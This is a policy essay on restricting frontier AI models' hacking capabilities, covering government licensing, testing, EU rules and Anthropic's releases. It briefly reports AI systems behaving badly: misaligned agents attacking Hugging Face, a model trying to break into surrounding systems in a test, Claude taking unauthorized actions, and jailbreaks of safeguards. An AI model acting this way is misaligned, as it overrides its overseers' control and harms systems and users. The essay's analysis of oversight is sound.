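This is probably right as a matter of law. Just Security argues that the administration needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully. But the Commerce Department used existing export-control law to shut down Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's point that the government has enormous power over these models but no clear legal standard for when to use it.

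OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after that shutdown. Tom's Hardware, citing sources, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Altman and told him not to release GPT-5.6 generally until government agencies had approved it. But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI may have wanted the government's cooperation anyway, but after 12 June it could hardly have felt free to refuse the government.

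Critics with different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order the start of an involuntary approval system, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls it licensing in all but name. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model. It worries mainly that an administration could use unpublished rules to give one political party early access and not the other, or to hold up a company it disliked.

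This worry has a real basis, because the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell a well-founded decision from a political one, even if officials act in good faith.

### What only a government can do

Models may have seen the answers to most public benchmarks in their training data, which weakens those tests. Classified testing avoids this problem if the agency keeps the tasks secret. The NSA could also test a model against copies of sensitive systems that no company may examine. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the classified benchmark as a foundation on which Congress could later build compulsory review. However, outside researchers can't check whether the test is any good.

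A government can also make rules for competing companies. Anthropic now argues for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Such a rule would weaken the excuse that a rival will release the same capability anyway, at least if it covers that rival.

The order's least discussed provisions deal with repairing software and installing the fixes, the slowest part of cyber defence. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, check the findings and prioritise patches. If Anthropic and OpenAI both scan the same open-source library, a clearinghouse can spare the library's volunteer maintainers two sets of reports. Anthropic has promised to take part. The Next Web reported in August that the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence.

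CISA was to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, which can include the covered models where appropriate. These organisations were the hardest for Project Glasswing to reach. Helping them doesn't require holding back any model, so it remains useful however quickly a successor arrives.

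### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AISI also tests models before release, by agreement with the companies, but it publishes many of its results. Customers and other governments can learn from its work in a way they can't from the NSA's. However, AISI has too little time for testing. It was still improving its jailbreaks of Fable 5 when Anthropic released the model. With thirty days, AISI and Anthropic would have learned much more about how long the safeguards could hold.

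European officials had to wait for access to Mythos. PPC Land reports that the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had an access agreement with Anthropic, 55 days after the company announced the Preview.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory normally needs independent outside evaluators for its riskiest models, but not for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference in capabilities, safeguards or other features that could foreseeably raise the risk.

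The second condition matters most when the earlier model was restricted. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview in April, but anyone could buy it. If the code counts wider access as a difference that raises the risk, as it should, a lower score alone would not let Anthropic skip the outside evaluation.

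## What would a sound access policy require?

A sound access policy would restrict a dangerous capability in every model that has it, and the company would publish in advance the conditions for lifting the restriction. By this standard, Anthropic tested its 2026 models well but did poorly at forecasting their successors and at giving people time to install fixes.

### Four positions

In April 2026 Anthropic's position was to restrict a dangerous model until its safeguards were ready. The main argument for this is that releasing a model too late is much easier to correct than releasing it too early. A company that waits too long loses sales and delays useful work, but it can end the wait at any time. If it releases too early, it can't take back the exploits criminals have written. Anthropic has since returned to this position. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed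 limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and that some launches have been delayed.

OpenAI prefers to verify users and widen access early. In May it wrote that it expected access to broaden as it got better at checking who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Wider access can protect people before they install a fix. For example, a network company can use GPT-5.5 to review rules that block likely attacks on a flaw while its customers wait for the patch.

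Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put resilience first. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences that don't depend on keeping models away from people. Against hacking, these could include automatic updates, tested backups and networks in which one stolen password doesn't open everything. Such defences work against attackers who use any company's model or no AI at all. The researchers call resilience the most neglected defence, though they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

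In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants the whole industry to slow down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents can do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers, but that an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

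*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many staff no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that some insiders want to stop training new ones. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable.

| Position | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence so far |
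|---|---|---|
| Restrict until safeguards are ready | Safeguards withstand long attacks by experts | Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June, but AISI got past parts of its safeguards within days |
| Verify users and widen access | Approved users rarely misuse models, and repairs speed up as access widens | Companies patch their own code quickly, but the rate of misuse by approved users is unknown |
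| Put resilience first | Unrestricted models arrive soon, and attacks on well-kept systems fail | GLM-5.3 arrived in about five months, and Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target |
| Slow down or hold back | Dangers grow faster than safety work, and companies use the extra time well | OpenAI tightened its security during its August pauses, but nobody has tested a longer slowdown |

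The evidence favours different positions for different skills. Safeguards have kept exploit-building from most of Anthropic's customers for months, which supports the company's April position. But they do nothing about GLM-5.3, and only resilience helps against that model. Amodei's proposal mainly addresses what models might do on their own, while an access policy mainly limits what customers can do with them. A slower pace would still help defenders, because each new generation of models gives them new flaws to repair.

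### Eight requirements

The table lists what a sound policy would need, starting with the requirements that have the best evidence.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach rules to a capability, not a model name | A cheaper model brings the skill back without safeguards | More blocked requests on everyday models | Evidence |
| Test every general model as hard as the specialist one | A company sells a successor without knowing it | Time and money at every release | Evidence |
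| Set the window by measured repair times | The restriction ends while most machines are still exposed | Other users wait longer | Evidence |
| Have outsiders check the claims | A company is the only judge of its own product | Slower releases and more people who could leak secrets | Evidence |
| Report results | Nobody can tell whether early access worked | Staff time, and possible clues for attackers | Some evidence |
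| Forecast the successor's date when the preview opens | Defenders plan for more time than they have | A wrong forecast misleads them | Argument |
| Publish conditions for widening, extending and ending the restriction | Sales pressure decides when it ends | Less freedom to respond to surprises | Argument |
| Decide in advance what to do if a rival gets there first | The company has to improvise under pressure | A ready excuse to weaken safeguards | Argument |

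### What the evidence supports most strongly

Opus 5.5 is the best argument for attaching access rules to capabilities rather than model names. It matched Mythos 5.1 on hacking tests after three weeks, and a rule limited to models called Mythos would not have covered it. The rule also has to name the capability precisely. GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into exploits, so a single rule for "hacking" would have been too strict for one skill or too loose for the other. Capability rules burden people who wanted a cheap coding assistant, such as Sonnet 5.5 users whose harmless requests now trigger cyber safeguards.

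Testing both models equally is practical, since Anthropic ran five cyber evaluations on Opus 5 and had AISI test it too. For a fair comparison, testers should turn off the safeguards on both and give them the same tools, time and token budget.

Repair times show that the 2026 windows were too short for most servers to be fixed, but they don't justify waiting until nearly every server has the fix. That would take more than ten months, and the GLM-5.3 weights were due after less than five. A better approach is to repair the most exposed systems first and extend the window only while no comparable unrestricted model exists.

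According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait limits internal research, not sales, but a company could give defenders the model during that time. If the number of unpatched servers halves every 87 days, about 11% would get an available fix within 14 days, 38% within 60 days and 51% within 90 days.

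How long a company should wait also depends on how good its safeguards are. Suppose it releases the model on day 63, when about 61% of servers still lack a fix issued on the first day, with safeguards that have a 20% chance of failing immediately. The expected share of servers exposed to the new capability is 20% of 61%, or about 12%. If the company instead waits until day 143 and releases without safeguards, the share is 32%. Releasing with safeguards therefore exposes fewer servers on average than waiting 80 more days and releasing without them, unless the safeguards' chance of failure is more than slightly over half (32 ÷ 61). The 20% is an assumption, and estimating the actual chance would require good testing.

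Outside testing has already found weaknesses that other tests missed, as AISI's jailbreaks of Fable 5 showed. Critics and companies disagree about who the outsiders should be. Amodei wants evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, and Anthropic had METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, test Opus 5.5 before release. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that by June he was also calling for mandatory government testing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. A sound policy needs both embedded evaluators, who can see problems during training that a government laboratory might never hear about, and a law that keeps companies from sending them away when their findings become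 inconvenient.

Published results have been useful too. VulnCheck could criticise the slow pace of open-source repairs only because Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings. Outsiders could judge much better whether early access worked if companies also published how many flaws the partners have fixed in their own products and how many machines have the fixes installed. Companies can publish these totals without naming any unfixed flaw.

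### What rests mostly on argument

Nobody has tested whether defenders do better when they know a successor's likely date, though it is hard to see how a hospital can plan its updates without one. Helen Toner's 2025 proposal for an "adaptation buffer" depends especially on forecasting because she expects restrictions to fail fairly soon. The differential access proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy depends on it less because it would, by default, keep the most dangerous capabilities with selected defenders. The 2026 lags in underlying capability fit Toner's view, but Anthropic's safeguards kept exploit-building from ordinary users for at least seven months, so selective access can outlast a model's lead in capability.

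A useful forecast would give separate date ranges for when a restricted capability will appear in rivals' products and in the company's own, because the company knows far more about its own. Publishing an exact date would reveal some of the company's plans to competitors, so a range of a month or two is a reasonable compromise.

The case for publishing conditions is that a company that hasn't committed to any can always decide its product is ready. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic already uses this approach with its own staff. Teams that it moved to security and safeguards work had to meet exit criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after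 Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause development shows how such commitments fail. The old rule required certainty about safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Requiring certainty makes for a bad rule because no company can meet it. Conditions that a company can test, such as a set number of days of outside attack without a universal jailbreak, are more likely to last. The company should be free to change a condition if it publicly explains the change before the release it affects.

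Planning for a rival's release is the hardest requirement for a company to meet alone. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would have developers tell one another when they find a dangerous capability, then all pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Without that support, a company can at least commit to testing the rival's model and deciding skill by skill whether to widen access to its own. It should give a skill to more defenders if anyone can already get it from the rival's model, and keep restricting skills that model lacks, since those restrictions still protect people.

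### Applying the requirements to two releases

The table judges Anthropic's two moves by what the company did and published at the time.

| Requirement | Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules attached to a capability | Partly met | Met |
| Equal testing | Met | Met |
| Window set by repair times | Not met | Not met |
| Outside checks | Partly met | Partly met |
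| Results reported | Partly met | Cannot be judged |
| Successor forecast at the start | Not met | Cannot be judged |
| Conditions published | Partly met | Partly met |
| Plan for a rival | Not met | Cannot be judged |

When Anthropic opened the Mythos Preview programme on 7 April, it made wider release conditional, in general terms, on being able to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It set no measurable standard and gave no date. It also had no written cyber threshold, although Fable 5's safeguards later distinguished between types of hacking request. The first clear notice came on 28 May, when Bloomberg reported that Mythos-level models would be widely available within weeks. Defenders who learned of the release from that report had 12 days' notice.

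The forecast of when rivals would catch up came only on 2 June, eight weeks into the preview, and Anthropic announced no plan for changing its own restrictions if they did. In the following week, the company went from calling its safeguards undeveloped to releasing Fable 5, and outsiders can't tell what final test the safeguards passed in that time.

The length of the preview clearly didn't depend on repairs, since Anthropic still called them the bottleneck a week before ending it. Several outside groups tested the safeguards, but AISI ran out of time before the release.

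Suppose Anthropic had followed all eight requirements. On 7 April it would have named the restricted skill as building complete exploits for well-defended software, and forecast a successor within, say, two to four months. When GPT-5.5 appeared later that month, testers would have compared the two models skill by skill. The results would have supported letting more defenders search their source code for flaws, because the public could already buy a model about as good at it. Anthropic opened those searches to everyone on 24 July. Opening them in late May, after the harder exploit tests came out, would have helped ordinary programmers two months sooner, though it would have helped some attackers too.

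The restriction on exploit-building would have stayed, since GPT-5.5 was far behind. If the published conditions had given outside testers another 30 days with Fable 5, the release would have moved to about 9 July, and the share of servers with an available fix would have risen from 39% to 52% by then. But every customer would have waited another month for a model that was much better at ordinary work. In hindsight, the extra month would have prevented little misuse, because the bypass that Amazon found in June was minor, but Anthropic couldn't have known that on 9 June.

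The move from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5 went better in one important respect, because the restrictions followed the capability. Although Opus 5.5 was cheaper and had an ordinary product name, Anthropic gave it cyber safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's, with a temporarily wider safety margin. Anthropic also ran the same hacking tests on both models, though the evidence for the comparison comes mainly from Anthropic itself.

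Fable 5.1 came out on the same day as Mythos 5.1, so there was no restricted period to base on repair times, and protection depended entirely on the safeguards. Anthropic said it was working to make the classifiers more robust and reduce false positives. From this, customers can tell roughly when the wider margin might shrink, but not what result would be good enough. Anthropic must have been well into developing Opus 5.5 when it released Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. Public documents don't show whether Anthropic had told its vetted security teams what was coming, what those teams repaired in the meantime, or whether it had a plan for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1.

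### Would delay only help a less careful rival?

Suppose a careful company holds back a model for three months. Its customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards, which uses the income to train a stronger model. Attackers get the capability anyway, and the careful company has less influence over what happens next. This is a serious objection to holding models back, because the leading companies are close together. Constantin reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when he announced that Anthropic had pushed its next model's training back from November to January.

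The objection is much weaker when a company restricts one skill and sells the rest of the model. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers had little reason to leave. Penetration testers did have a reason, but a trusted access programme can keep many of them as customers.

Short delays to whole models may also harm companies less than they fear. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Astra still reached the market within days of Mythos 5.1. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption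 had spread over the weekend.

A careful company can also influence its rivals by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is also drawing others into a race for capability, and that the standard at its "top" is still far too low. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

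*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* challenges the objection more directly, arguing that it ignores many other effects a unilateral pause could have. One possible effect is political, since a leading company that gave up income to slow down would make its warnings harder to dismiss as marketing and might make a law more likely. This is speculative, and a company that paused for long could lose its lead before any law passed.

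A law that covered every leading developer would answer the objection best, at least within one country. Amodei's November proposal has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. He wants it to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems can become on the same day as Amodei's proposal.

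Neither plan would bind a Chinese developer of open-weight models unless China agreed to it. The competition objection is therefore still a strong argument against a long pause by one company or even one country, but it is a poor reason to let ordinary users build exploits today, because most customers would hardly notice the block.

### Could a company keep the model to itself?

Mills reports a debate inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Criminals couldn't send requests to these models, and rivals couldn't train their own models on the answers. The public could still benefit from what the models produced. Anthropic has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

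But restricting customers' access doesn't stop a model from causing harm by itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. OpenAI later built a test based on that attack, with hacking tasks so hard that a model might try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Better training may have reduced the danger, but a company can only find out by testing each new model, including those it never plans to sell.

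Keeping a model private creates other problems. Thieves could still steal the weights, and outside researchers would know less about what the strongest models can do. Defenders would lose a tool that might help them prepare for the next open-weight release. The company could also use the model to build still stronger ones, widening the gap between what it has and what everyone else is ready for. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged part of this, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

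A model nobody can yet control would be more dangerous if millions of people could use it than if only one company could, so it makes sense to restrict it to internal use temporarily. A sound policy would treat the start of internal use as a kind of release. Constantin reports that Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Embedded evaluators could check that the company follows its own limits, and a published review date would stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by default.

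The burden on companies would be considerable, because they use their best models to do research and write code. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small test of whether they will accept that burden, and the wait covers only research on improving future models.

A permanent hold would also lose much of its purpose over time. Once an open-weight model can build the same exploits, attackers no longer need the older model, but the hold still keeps it from the people repairing the software.
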